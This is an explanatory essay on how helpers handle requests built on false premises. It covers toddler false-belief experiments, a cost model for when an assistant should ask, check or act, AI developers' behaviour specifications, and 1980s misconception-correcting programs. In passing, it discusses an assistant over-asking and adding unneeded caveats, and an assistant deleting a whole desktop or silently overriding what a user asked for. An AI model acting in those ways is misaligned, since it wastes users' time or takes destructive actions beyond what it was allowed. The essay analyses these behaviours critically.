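The philosopher Pierre Jacob objected that children who see the adult at the third box may be baffled, remember that the adult is wrong about where the toy is, and decide that the toy is the most useful thing to bring. These children would be using the adult's false belief to decide how to help, but not to explain the pulling. In Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues' *Do infants understand false beliefs?* (2018), Priewasser and two co-authors reply that baffled children should then have fetched the toy less often than children whose adult pulled at the first box. In fact,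 69% of children fetched the toy when the adult pulled at the third box, compared with 63% when the adult pulled at the first.

They do accept that the children may have noticed that the adult didn't know where the toy was, since people who know where something is don't need help finding it. But a child can notice this without attributing a false belief to the adult. Similarly, a ticket clerk can notice that a traveller hasn't seen the new timetable without realising that the traveller thinks the 9:15 still runs. Either thought is enough to make the clerk speak up, but only the second explains why the traveller asked for that train.

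The third box therefore shows that children could produce the original result without thinking about beliefs, though some children may have thought about them.

### Tricks and full hands

Allen had earlier tried to separate the readings with children aged three to five. In one condition, the adult missed the switch, came back and pulled at the box that held the toy. The adult should have thought this box was empty, so Allen reasoned that children who used the adult's belief would conclude that the adult wanted an empty box and would open the other one, which was empty. Instead, 18 of 22 children opened the box with the toy, about the same share as in the ordinary version of the task (21 of 25).

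Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, replied that the adult was pulling at the box that held the toy, so a child had to ignore both the toy and the pulling to choose the empty one. This is a serious flaw, because a child who just followed the adult's gesture would make the same choice as one who thought the adult wanted the toy. Even Priewasser and colleagues, who agree with Allen's general view, were not persuaded. Someone who tries to open a box they think is empty may want that particular box, not just any empty one.

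In Allen's other new condition, the adult and child were hiding toys from Oscar the Grouch, who was collecting them for his garbage can. While the adult was away, the assistant moved the toys from one box to the other. The adult came back with both hands full of more toys and tried the box that was now full. An empty box was clearly useful here, and 11 of 23 children opened the empty one. Most of the three-year-olds still chose the box with the toys, while three-quarters of the five-year-olds chose the empty box. Allen concluded that older children work out what an adult wants from the kind of situation. Buttelmann answered that children find it harder to reason about a person who wants to avoid something, and that results from preschoolers are weak evidence about toddlers.

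Buttelmann's best evidence that the trick doesn't explain everything comes from a task without one. Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014), in *Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*, showed infants several boxes with pictures of toy blocks on them. The first three held blocks, which the adult used to start a tower. The fourth held a spoon. The adult either saw the spoon or was out of the room when the assistant opened the box. Later the adult came in with a bowl, reached for the fourth box and said "I need it." The infant could then hand over a block or a spoon from elsewhere in the room.

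Twelve of 18 infants gave a block to an adult who had missed the surprise, and 12 of 18 gave a spoon to an adult who had seen it. The assistant acted equally surprised in both conditions, so secrecy can't account for the difference. But the difference is small, and the researchers excluded another 21 infants, 11 of whom had picked an object but kept it or given it to a parent. If those 11 are included, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The result may also have a simpler explanation. The adult who missed the surprise had dealt only with blocks, so another block could have seemed the obvious thing to bring.

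### Whether other laboratories get the same results

Several groups repeated the caterpillar task, with mixed results. According to Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, three studies, including Priewasser's, found that children behaved differently when the adult had missed the switch, but did not find that most children made the expected choice in both conditions. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois found no effect. They seated children at a table so that fewer would drop out, and only 37% of those whose adult had missed the switch chose the toy's box. When they moved the boxes slightly further away, the share rose to 58%, which was still no better than chance.

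The journal *Cognitive Development* published several such studies together in 2018 and invited three researchers who had earlier reported positive findings to comment. In *Invited Commentary*, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018) counted more than 30 published reports, using 11 methods, that children between 6 and 36 months understood false beliefs. They attributed many of the failures to changes in procedure or to children being unmotivated or inattentive. They suggested that in the table version of the caterpillar task, children grabbed a box on impulse because the boxes were so close.

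Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, who include many of the researchers behind the failed replications, replied that the number of positive reports proves little if failures tend to go unpublished. The experience of Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) shows how this can happen. They made four attempts to reproduce published findings as groundwork for new experiments, and had not originally planned to publish those attempts separately.

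The positive reports also came from few laboratories. Of 15 publications that measured how long infants look at a surprising event, 11 were by Baillargeon and her former students. Children who pass one of the tests for infants are not especially likely to pass another, though they should be if the tests measure the same ability. With the tests for older children, those who pass one are more likely to pass another. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether the original findings were wrong.

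The sefo task matters more for this dispute because the adult treats both objects alike, so a child can't succeed just by fetching the toy the adult likes. In *Actions do not speak louder than words*, Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) repeated the task in two laboratories with several age groups.

| Age | Adult missed the swap: child chose the other box | Adult saw the swap: child chose the box the adult pointed to |
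|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 9 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 2 years, original task | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 2 years, adult needs the object for a game | 6 of 24 | 10 of 12 |
| 3 years | 8 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| 3½ to 4½ years | 0 of 24 | Not tested |

Half or fewer of the children at each age chose the other box when the adult had missed the swap. The two-year-olds nearly always chose the box the adult pointed to. Giving the adult a better reason to want one particular object didn't help, and neither did letting children find out after each attempt whether they had chosen correctly.

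The 17-month-olds were the same age as the original group, but the procedure differed. Many of them struggled with the warm-up, so the researchers relaxed the standard for passing it, and the adult said "I want to play with this!" instead of using the word "sefo". Neither change is likely to have caused the failure. Infants who met the original standard did no better than the others, and the original study had found that using "sefo" made no difference.

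Adults who watched a video of the task mostly chose the other box, so the task can measure an understanding of false beliefs. But it may be too hard for young children because they struggle to ignore pointing. Wenzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which one person hid an object while another covered their eyes, and three- and four-year-olds had to say which of them knew where it was. The children usually chose the hider, but when both people pointed, they did no better than chance. A child might therefore know that the adult is mistaken and still choose the box the adult points to.

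The three-year-olds' results provide some support for this. Six of the 24 whose adult had missed the swap told the adult about the stranger or the switched objects. Five of those six fetched the right object, compared with only three of the other 18. A few children of that age evidently noticed the adult's mistake and acted on it, but most did neither.

Earlier repetitions of the sefo task also had mixed results. Two-year-olds in one study, and three- and four-year-olds in another, chose at random when the adult had missed the swap. In a third study, the adult wore sunglasses and children learned whether the adult could see through them. Three-year-olds passed, but 18-month-olds passed only when they learned about the sunglasses before the swap rather than after.

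More recent work has not settled the question. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known test of where two-year-olds look before a person reaches for something. The team, which included two of the original authors, tested 160 children and found no evidence that they anticipated the person's action at all. Without that anticipation, the test can't show whether children use a person's beliefs to predict what the person will do. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) also reports that many infant studies have failed to reproduce the 2007 result, though it describes the method as reliable for adults.

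By contrast, *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (2022) found that what another person believed about an object affected how long 14-month-olds searched for it in a box. The paper suggests that search time may reveal an understanding that a choice between two boxes does not. Even if it does, an infant who tracks a belief in this way may not yet be able to use it to help someone.

### Three-year-olds who know better

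Children can correct a mistaken request without working out what the adult believes, provided they can see what the adult is trying to do. In *When Kids Know Better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an adult ask three-year-olds for a particular object that wouldn't work for the task, such as a cracked cup to pour water into, when an intact one was also available. The children often handed over the object that would work instead.

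The paper's subtitle calls this paternalistic helping. It is mild because the child overrides the adult's choice of cup but not the wish to pour water. The child's choice is also right by the informed-request test, because an adult who knew about the crack would ask for the other cup.

However, the child doesn't need to go through the steps of that test. The child only needs to see that the adult wants to pour water and know that a cracked cup leaks, without considering what the adult believes about the cup. In Priewasser and colleagues' account, the child likewise doesn't need to consider the adult's belief about the caterpillar. The finding is therefore good evidence that three-year-olds look beyond the words of a request to its purpose, but it does little to show that they understand why the adult made a bad request.

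In the original caterpillar study and in Priewasser's repetition of it, most toddlers whose adult had missed the switch brought the toy instead of just opening the box the adult was pulling. Toddlers in those studies therefore often gave a mistaken adult useful help, but the claim that they did so by working out the adult's false belief is much less well supported. The results with the third box weakened that claim for the caterpillar task, and the sefo result, which was harder to explain in any other way, did not replicate.

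A child can help without considering the adult's beliefs as long as the adult's goal is obvious, but this approach fails when the same request could come from either a mistaken adult or an informed one. For example, an adult who knows that a cup is cracked may ask for it in order to glue it, and a child who thinks only about pouring water will wrongly bring an intact one.

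## Choosing whether to comply, repair, correct or ask

A child who can't tell whether an adult wants to pour water from a cracked cup or mend it could ask, but people don't want a helper who asks about every cup. Whether to ask depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be, compared with the inconvenience of asking.

### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability that a request's premise is false, *L* the loss if the hearer carries out the request anyway, and *a* the cost of interrupting the speaker. A hearer who always complies loses *p·L* on average. A hearer who always asks pays *a* every time, even when the request is sound, but avoids the loss. Asking is therefore cheaper when

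p·L > a

If *p* is 0.13, as in the estimate for chatbot questions, *L* must be more than about 7.7 times *a*. A question that takes a traveller one minute to answer is worth asking only if acting on the mistake would waste about eight minutes or more.

This assumes that the question reveals the mistake, which it may not. A traveller who thinks the 9:15 still runs will say yes to "Are you sure you want the 9:15?" If only a share *s* of mistaken speakers discover the mistake when asked, the condition becomes *s·p·L* > *a*. If one in five does, the loss has to be more than 38 times the burden of asking. It works better to say "I can't find a 9:15 in the new timetable. Do you need to arrive by noon?" because this gives the traveller a reason to reconsider.

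*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. This comparison gave two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the upper one and asked in between.

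Whether to ask depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that the premise is false. Let *L* be the loss from complying with a mistaken request, *a* the cost of asking, and *F* the cost of wrongly treating a sound request as mistaken, for example by booking a different train. Complying costs *p·L* on average, asking costs *a*, and treating the request as mistaken costs (1 − *p*)·*F* on average, provided the hearer picks the right substitute when the premise is false. Asking is cheapest when *p* is between *a/L* and 1 − *a/F*. If a question costs £2, a wasted ticket £60 and a needless change of train £20, the hearer should ask when *p* is between about 3% and 90%. If both errors cost only £3 and a question still costs £2, asking is never cheapest, and the hearer should go with the more likely reading.

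### Checking first

A hearer can often check the facts without interrupting the speaker. Suppose a reliable check costs *c*, asking costs *a*, and the premise is false with probability *p*. If the hearer asks only when the check finds a false premise, the average cost is *c* + *p·a*. When *c* is below (1 − *p*)·*a*, this is less than the cost of always asking. If asking costs £2 and *p* is 0.13, checking is better when it costs less than £1.74, as it does for a clerk with a timetable on the counter.

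An unreliable check is less useful, but it can still change the decision. At Gemini 3 Flash's error rates on Syn-QA² with web search, a rejection raises *p* from 13% to 37%, and an acceptance lowers it to about 1.2%. After a rejection, asking is worthwhile if the loss is more than 2.7 times the burden of asking; after an acceptance, the loss must be about 82 times that burden. Outside that range, the hearer would do the same thing whatever the result, so the check is not worth running. Because *p* is only 37% after a rejection, the hearer may be justified in asking a question but not in flatly saying that the speaker is wrong.

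Checks also make people wait. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking settings in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

### Once the hearer knows the premise is false

If the clerk has looked and the 9:15 has gone, complying is pointless. Whether to choose another train or ask depends on how likely the best substitute is to suit the traveller. In the earlier calculation, the 8:50 suited 83% of travellers who asked for the 9:15. If *M* is the harm of a wrong train and *a* is the inconvenience of a question, choosing the 8:50 without asking causes an average harm of 0.17·*M*, which is less than *a* as long as *M* is less than about 5.9 times *a*. For travellers with large suitcases, the best train suited only 54%, so the limit falls to about 2.2 times *a*.

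Having several substitutes is a reason to ask only if they serve different goals, which two meeting rooms of the same size usually don't.

When no substitute is worth offering, as with the bug that a teammate fixed yesterday, the colleague should tell the developer that it is already fixed and stop there. It helps to include the evidence, for example that the fix went out in yesterday's release. If the developer has just seen the bug again, they can then tell where the colleague's information is out of date.

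### Two bookings and a deletion

An employee asks an assistant to buy a £60 train ticket for Friday's planning meeting. The assistant can't see the organiser's calendar, and there is a 13% chance that the meeting has moved. Asking would take £2 worth of the employee's time, and the employee would check the invitation before answering.

If the ticket is non-refundable, buying it risks an average of £7.80, so the assistant should ask.

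If the employee can cancel for a £5 fee and would always notice a mistake in time, the expected loss from buying the ticket is only 65p, and the assistant should just buy it. If only half of mistaken employees notice in time, the average loss from a mistake is £32.50 and the expected cost of buying is £4.23, which is more than the cost of asking. The assistant could instead buy the ticket and then send a short message giving the date, the meeting and the deadline for cancelling. Reading it might take 50p worth of the employee's time, but if it raises the share who notice in time to 95%, the total expected cost falls to £1.51.

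| Response | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without comment | £4.23 | £7.80 |
| Buy and report | £1.51 | £8.30 |
| Ask first | £2.00 | £2.00 |

In the third case, a user tells an assistant to delete a folder called "drafts-2", saying that it contains only copies of the files in "drafts". The user has mixed up two folders, and "drafts-2" holds the only version of work that would cost £5,000 to redo. The assistant has no reason to suspect a mistake like this and puts the chance of one at 1%.

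| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Delete the folder | £50.00 |
| Ask "Are you sure?" (one mistaken user in five looks) | £42.00 |
| Move it to the recycle bin and report (nine in ten notice in time and restore it for £5) | £5.55 |
| Compare the folders (5p) and show the user any files that differ | £0.07 |

With a loss this large, the assistant would need to be more than 99.96% sure of the premise for deleting the folder to be cheaper than asking a £2 question that reliably exposed the mistake. Asking "Are you sure?" would not reliably expose it, since a user who has confused two folders is sure. The comparison is far cheaper because it usually finds no differences and so interrupts almost nobody. If it covered only file names and missed one bad case in a hundred, its cost would rise to about 57p, still the lowest in the table.

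The recycle bin makes the deletion only partly reversible, as the refund does for the booking. One mistaken user in ten still loses the work, and that risk accounts for most of the £5.55.

### Telling the user before or after

Asking first protects the user even if the action can't be undone, but waiting for a reply is also risky. Suppose the employee is asleep, there is a 30% chance that the last seat will sell before they reply, and missing it would cost £40. The seat matters only if the meeting is still on Friday, which is 87% likely, so waiting adds £10.44 to the £2 cost of asking, for a total of £12.44. Buying even the non-refundable ticket is now the better choice because its expected cost is £7.80.

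Reporting afterwards avoids the wait, but it helps only if the user reads the report while they can still undo the action. A third option is to announce a plan and carry on unless the user objects. OpenAI describes a feature like this in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start so the user can redirect it while it works. This suits an hour of research with the user at the screen, but a deletion that takes less than a second leaves almost no time to object.

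Acting without telling the user is usually the worst response. It costs the most in the refundable booking example, and a silent repair would also leave the user with the false belief.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, an instruction does not apply if the model suspects it is mistaken, and the model should be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction. In one example, an assistant is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent this, the model should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and ask where appropriate. A wrong assumption about those actions has a large *L*.

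OpenAI has since revised the document several times. An August 2026 update clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

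*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version of the Spec that criticises both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and can raise these with the user. But a guess about what the user would choose on reflection does not count as the user's choice.

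That passage limits how a model may use the informed-request test. Working out what the traveller would ask for if they knew about the 9:15 is a good way to decide what to mention or offer, but the model still needs permission to buy the 8:50. The traveller can give that permission in advance. Under principles that OpenAI added in September 2025, an agent may act where the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs. A traveller who says "Any train that gets me there by noon, up to £60" has already agreed to the 8:50.

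Under the same principles, agents should prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Another rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, if an agent is 99% sure that "drafts-2" belongs to a simulation, deleting it still carries a 1% chance of destroying somebody's files.

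*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model should state its assumption or ask when an action is unclear, sensitive or expensive. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The cost rule supports asking too. If 1% of such changes are fraudulent and the bill is £800, paying without asking risks £8 on average, compared with perhaps £2 for asking.

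The answer in that case is obvious, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples, like it, are too obvious to teach the model much about hard cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user asks for one bug fix and Claude notices other bugs, it should point them out but need not fix them. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's reliance on character and virtue, but the two documents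 give much the same practical advice on mistaken requests.

### How users react

The £2 cost of a question is an invented figure, and the actual downside of asking depends partly on how good the question is. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, studied people using a search engine that sometimes asked what they meant. Good questions improved people's results and satisfaction, but poor and middling ones did harm, and the researchers concluded that it might be better not to ask those. These questions were about what users wanted, however, and people may react differently to a question that implies they have made a mistake.

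There is less evidence on corrections. Raters in Kim and colleagues' study preferred explanations to unexplained refusals, but they were judging replies to other people's questions, and none of their own plans depended on the answers.

Commercial developers have also received complaints about too much caution. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends that could interrupt a conversation, citing user feedback. Two days later it promoted GPT-5.4 as needing "less back and forth". These product announcements give no figures, but they suggest that users notice interruptions more readily than the mistakes those interruptions prevent.

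### Where the rule goes wrong

The calculation's 13% estimate of *p* comes from questions to chatbots, not instructions to agents, and its confidence interval runs from 8% to 21%. As *p* rises across that range, the smallest loss that justifies a question falls from 12.5 to 4.8 times the cost of asking. For the non-refundable ticket, asking is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 3%, so the answer doesn't change. For the refundable one, buying and reporting is cheaper only while *p* is below about 19%, so asking is cheaper at the top of the interval.

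An assistant can improve on the average by using evidence about the particular request, but that evidence may be wrong too. It might suspect that the meeting has moved because it remembers an earlier conversation that mentioned Thursday, when the organiser has since moved it back to Friday. Cornelißen reports that under the October 2026 Spec, models should allow for remembered context being out of date and never let a preference inferred from context override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

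The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing £5,000 as equal to a certain loss of £50. A company might accept that, but a student whose folder holds the only copy of their thesis probably wouldn't.

Sometimes someone other than the user would bear the loss. If "drafts-2" belongs partly to a colleague, *L* should include the colleague's work, and the user's "yes" is not enough. The assistant may have to ask the colleague instead. The October 2026 Spec made controlling side effects a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it. That is reasonable for the user's own files but less so for someone else's.

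The person with the false belief may also be absent. Suppose a railway sets up a booking assistant and instructs it to recommend the 9:15 to anyone who needs to arrive by noon, then withdraws the train and forgets to update the instruction. The assistant can't question the developer during a sale. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself, so the assistant should at least consider what the railway would want if it remembered the change. The railway almost certainly wouldn't want it to recommend a train that no longer runs.

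Finally, the rule applies to each question separately, but a user receives all of them. An assistant that makes twenty doubtful bookings a day could justify every question on its own and still wear the employee out. Each additional question is more annoying, which raises *a*, and the employee starts to approve them without reading, which lowers *s*. Once the employee thinks about fewer than about a quarter of the questions, even asking about the non-refundable ticket does more harm than good. The assistant can ask only when the expected loss is largest, or put several questions in one message, though an employee can skim a list of twenty as easily as twenty separate messages.

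## What a correction should say

A ticket clerk can correct a traveller by saying only, "There is no 9:15." The traveller then knows that one belief was false, but may still have the old timetable it came from, and may next ask for another withdrawn train. The traveller also still needs a way to reach the coast by noon.

In the 1980s several researchers tried to work out what else a correction should contain and how a program could produce it. Kaplan's CO-OP could identify the part of a question that matched nothing, but could not explain why the user had expected a match. Paris wrote in *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, a survey of question-answering programs, that Kaplan and Mays had concentrated on detecting misconceptions. *Varieties of User Misconceptions* (Webber and Mays, 1983) covered both detection and correction, and Kathleen McCoy then made correction her main subject.

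### The whale and the fish

In *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, McCoy (1988) studied transcripts of people seeking advice from other people or from what they thought were expert computer systems. When a misconception mattered to the conversation, the adviser typically denied the false claim, stated the true one and gave a justification, which often addressed the reasoning that might have led to the mistake.

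Suppose a user says that whales are fish. The assistant replies that they are mammals, not fish. It then acknowledges that whales have fins and live in the water, as fish do, but explains that whales have lungs and feed their young with milk, whereas fish have gills.

A program can correct a user who thinks whales are fish by comparing a list of whale features with a list of fish features. The shared features suggest why the user made the mistake, and the differences show why it is a mistake. Mentioning the shared features is useful because a user who hears only that whales aren't fish might begin to doubt that they have fins.

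If the conversation has just been about sharks, the user may instead believe that whales are fish because they are large and frightening like sharks, which are fish. The reply should then compare whales with sharks. McCoy's program, ROMPER, gives a bare denial, "No, they are mammals," only when it finds neither similarity in its record of the user's beliefs and so cannot identify the source of the mistake.

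ROMPER handles false beliefs about an object's features in a similar way. If a user thinks whales have gills, it might reply, "No, they breathe through lungs. Were you thinking of sharks?" Without the question about sharks, a user who had confused the two animals might object that ROMPER had just said they had gills. A question also suits a guess, since the user can answer no.

### How the conversation changes the correction

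The likely confusion depends on what the user has been talking about. In McCoy's main example, an investor asks about the penalty for cashing in a Treasury bill early. Treasury bills have no such penalty, but two similar investments do.

| Feature | Treasury bill | Money market certificate | Treasury bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to maturity | 3 months | 3 months | 7 years |
| Denominations | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
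| Issuer | US government | Commercial bank | US government |
| Sold by | Federal Reserve | Commercial bank | Federal Reserve |
| Safety | High | Medium | High |
| Early withdrawal penalty | None | 10% | 20% |

ROMPER gives each feature a weight that depends on the topic. To compare two investments, it adds the weights of the features on which they match and subtracts the weights of those on which they differ. McCoy adapted this measure from the psychologist Amos Tversky.

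One investor has asked for short-term savings in small amounts, so maturity and denominations have a weight of 1, safety has 0.5 and the other features have 0. The money market certificate scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 for similarity to the Treasury bill, while the bond scores 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. ROMPER therefore generates a question about whether the investor was thinking of money market certificates.

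Another investor wants something safe from the government. Issuer and safety now each have a weight of 1 and seller has a weight of 0.5, so the certificate scores −2.5 and the bond scores 2.5. For this investor, ROMPER outputs a question about Treasury bonds instead.

Both investors hold the same false belief and get the same denial, but the guess about the belief's source differs. ROMPER cannot identify the topic, so someone has to specify which set of weights to use. McCoy suggests that the user's goal and the features already mentioned could determine the choice, but leaves open when a program should switch sets.

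### A plan that would not work

Many mistaken requests rest on a false belief about what an action will achieve, rather than about an object. To correct one, a program has to recognise the user's plan even though it believes the plan would fail. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, points out that earlier programs could not do this reliably because they assumed that the user and the program had the same beliefs about actions.

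Pollack treats a plan as a state of mind. People have a plan if they intend to do certain things, believe they can do them and believe that doing them will achieve their goal. These beliefs don't have to be true.

In her example, someone wants to talk to Kathy and asks, "Do you know the phone number at the hospital?" The hospital has already discharged Kathy. The person answering can reason as follows:

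1. The caller intends to ring the hospital in order to talk to Kathy.
2. Ringing a place is a way to talk to someone who is there.
3. The caller must therefore believe that Kathy is still at the hospital.
4. She is not, so the call will not achieve its purpose.

The correction should address where Kathy is, because the answerer and the caller disagree only about that, not about how telephones work. "That won't work" would leave the caller wondering whether the hospital had changed its number. "Kathy has already left the hospital" identifies the mistake, and adding her home number lets the caller talk to her without the number they asked for.

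Pollack's longer example shows how much the explanation can vary. A user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it.

| What the user has wrong | What the reply should say |
|---|---|
| The system has no such setting. | There is no such setting, but moving the file to a password-protected directory would keep Tom out. |
| Tom is the system manager. | This command changes the setting, but it won't keep Tom out, because he is the system manager. |
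| File permissions do not apply to the system manager. | This command changes the setting, but it won't keep Tom out, because permissions don't apply to the system manager. |

A user who is told only that the setting would not keep Tom out cannot tell which belief to give up. They need to hear whichever fact they don't already know, whether that is Tom's job, the permissions, or both.

To find the missing fact, Pollack's program, SPIRIT, starts from its own beliefs. It may assume that the user knows how permissions work but is wrong about Tom. Or it may assume that the user believes a version of the rule that leaves out one condition, such as the exception for the system manager.

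Sometimes the answerer can't identify a false belief that would explain a request. If someone wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head, Pollack thinks "Huh?" may be a perfectly reasonable reply. A clarifying question is more useful than a denial here because the answerer doesn't know which belief to correct.

### True answers that create false beliefs

A true reply can still mislead, as when CO-OP's predecessors answered "None". *Preventing False Inferences*, by Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, extended the problem to users who may have had no false belief when they asked. The philosopher Paul Grice had listed a rule of conversation that begins "Do not say what you believe to be false". Joshi and his colleagues added that speakers who expect a true statement to suggest something false should say enough to prevent it.

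For example, suppose someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but unlike most associate professors, he doesn't have tenure. "Yes" would be true, but the questioner would probably assume that Sam has tenure. Answering "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure" prevents this.

Instructions can mislead in the same way. In one email program, users could exit at any time by typing QUIT, but pressing the return key worked only after they had read all the selected messages. If an expert mentions only the return key, the user may later try it with messages still unread and fail to exit.

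The case closest to a mistaken request is a student who asks near the end of term whether they can still drop a course. It is too late, so "No" is correct. But students expect an adviser to mention any alternative, so a student who hears only "No" may conclude that there is none. The adviser should say that the student can take an "incomplete", which gives more time to finish the work. If there is no alternative, the adviser should say that too, so the student can stop looking for one.

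A correction can also leave the listener with a false belief. If a clerk says only "The 9:15 no longer runs", a traveller may conclude that no train arrives before noon. If the clerk offers the 8:50 without mentioning that it requires a change of trains, the traveller may assume that it is direct, like the 9:15.

Almost any sentence could lead somebody to a false conclusion, so Joshi and colleagues require a speaker to prevent only conclusions that conflict with the facts already in focus when the speaker prepares the answer. A clerk looking up the 9:15 train sees the 8:50 on the same page and should mention it, but need not consider what the traveller will conclude about buses. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet defined precisely which facts are in focus.

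To choose the right extra information, the program must infer both what the user asked for and what the user ultimately wants, which Paris considers very hard. A student who asks to take Graph Theory to meet an elective requirement has stated the purpose, but if the student asks only whether the course is open, the program may not detect that it won't count toward the requirement.

### Advice for puzzled computer users

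*Recognizing and Responding to Plan-Oriented Misconceptions* (Quilici, Dyer and Flowers, 1988) describes AQUA, a program for beginners using Unix, an operating system that people control by typing commands. When a user had a false belief, AQUA looked for an explanation of why the belief was wrong and another of why the user might hold it.

Deleting a file requires permission to write to the directory that contains it. In the main example, a user concludes that it requires owning the directory. Ownership matters only to users who lack write permission, because the owner can grant it. The user has mistaken a way of meeting the requirement for the requirement itself. If a reply explains this, users who already have write permission also learn that they can delete the file.

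Quilici and colleagues described ten general patterns of this kind, including these:

| What the user believes | What may have caused the belief |
|---|---|
| Creating a file requires deleting another one. | Deleting a file is one way to free space, but the user could also ask the administrator for more. |
| Editing files requires a "smart" terminal. | One editor needs such a terminal, but another does not. |
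| Pressing the up arrow deleted 20 messages. | The key cut the connection, and the messages moved to a file where the mail program does not look. |

The user with the missing messages had asked how to get them back. Saying only that the up arrow doesn't delete messages would be true but wouldn't help much. The user also learns from the explanation that the messages still exist and where to find them.

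Many tutoring programs of the time stored a list of known mistakes with a reply to each, and couldn't handle any others. AQUA could also handle mistakes that nobody had anticipated, as long as they fit one of its ten patterns.

AQUA accepted a pattern once it had confirmed the relevant facts about Unix. This showed only that the user could have made the mistake in that way. Calistri observed that Pollack's work and AQUA generally ignored ambiguity, and a confident explanation of the wrong cause could puzzle the user.

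### Combining the parts

Each of these programs produced one kind of help, but people often give several at once. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent* (Cheikes, 1989) again uses transcripts as evidence, in which a single reply may answer a question, identify a misconception, and describe and justify an alternative. A program that joined the output of several others would produce long and sometimes repetitive replies.

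Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, proposed that a program first list everything it might usefully say, then rate the items and choose among them. It can drop an item that another makes unnecessary, or rank correcting a misconception above answering the question.

The program then reviews its choices to see whether they create a need for something else, a step that Cheikes and Webber call reflection. In their example, a user reports that a laser printer is down and asks for the office number of Ira, who can fix it. The reply develops in stages:

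1. Ira is not in his office, so ringing it won't get the printer fixed. The reply should say that he is out.
2. The user would still have a broken printer. The reply should therefore suggest ringing Dawn and give her extension.
3. The user may not know why Dawn would help. The reply should add that she may be able to fix the printer and can page Ira if necessary.

The finished reply takes three short sentences and never gives Ira's number. Each part answers a question that the previous part would raise.

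The order of the parts matters too. The printer reply begins with the correction, but Pollack's replies about Tom give the command before the warning that it won't keep him out. A user who copies the command and stops reading will think the file is private. Beginning with the warning would be safer. The command can come first when it is still useful and the correction concerns only a detail.

A full correction can be short. A ticket clerk might say, "The 9:15 stopped running last month, so your timetable may be out of date. The 8:50 gets in before noon, but you'd have to change." If the traveller has no timetable in hand, the clerk can leave out the guess about where the mistake came from.

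### Why these programs stayed small

CO-OP needed little more than a new lexicon to work with a new database, but the programs that gave fuller corrections needed far more. For each subject, ROMPER needed a classification of objects with their features, a matching record of what the user believed, and weights for every topic that might come up. It also needed the misconception to be identified beforehand.

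SPIRIT handled only a few examples about email. AQUA covered basic commands for files, directories and email, and was tested on at least two mistakes for each pattern. It had to be given a list of the user's beliefs, but users rarely state these, so a program has to infer them from complaints such as "I checked and I own the file."

Someone had to write all this knowledge again for each new subject, the problem Sparck Jones had identified, and find out what each new user believed. McCoy and Pollack also assumed that the program's information was right whenever it conflicted with the user's beliefs, which is reasonable for a small, carefully checked model but riskier for a large one.

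McCoy, Pollack, and Quilici and colleagues also reported no experiment showing that users learned more or did better with the longer replies. Quilici and colleagues judged AQUA's replies to be similar to those of the human advisers they had observed, and sometimes more informative. The transcripts are good evidence of what advisers say, but shorter replies might have worked as well.

The field then moved away from hand-built models. McShane's *Natural Language Understanding* (2017) describes the previous 25 years of mainstream work as "knowledge-lean", applying statistical methods to large collections of text.

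### Corrections by language models

Language models learn about whales, hospitals and Unix from text, so nobody has to enter facts such as the features of a fish by hand. Recent tests suggest that the models can often state what is wrong with a request but less often use that knowledge to give a useful reply.

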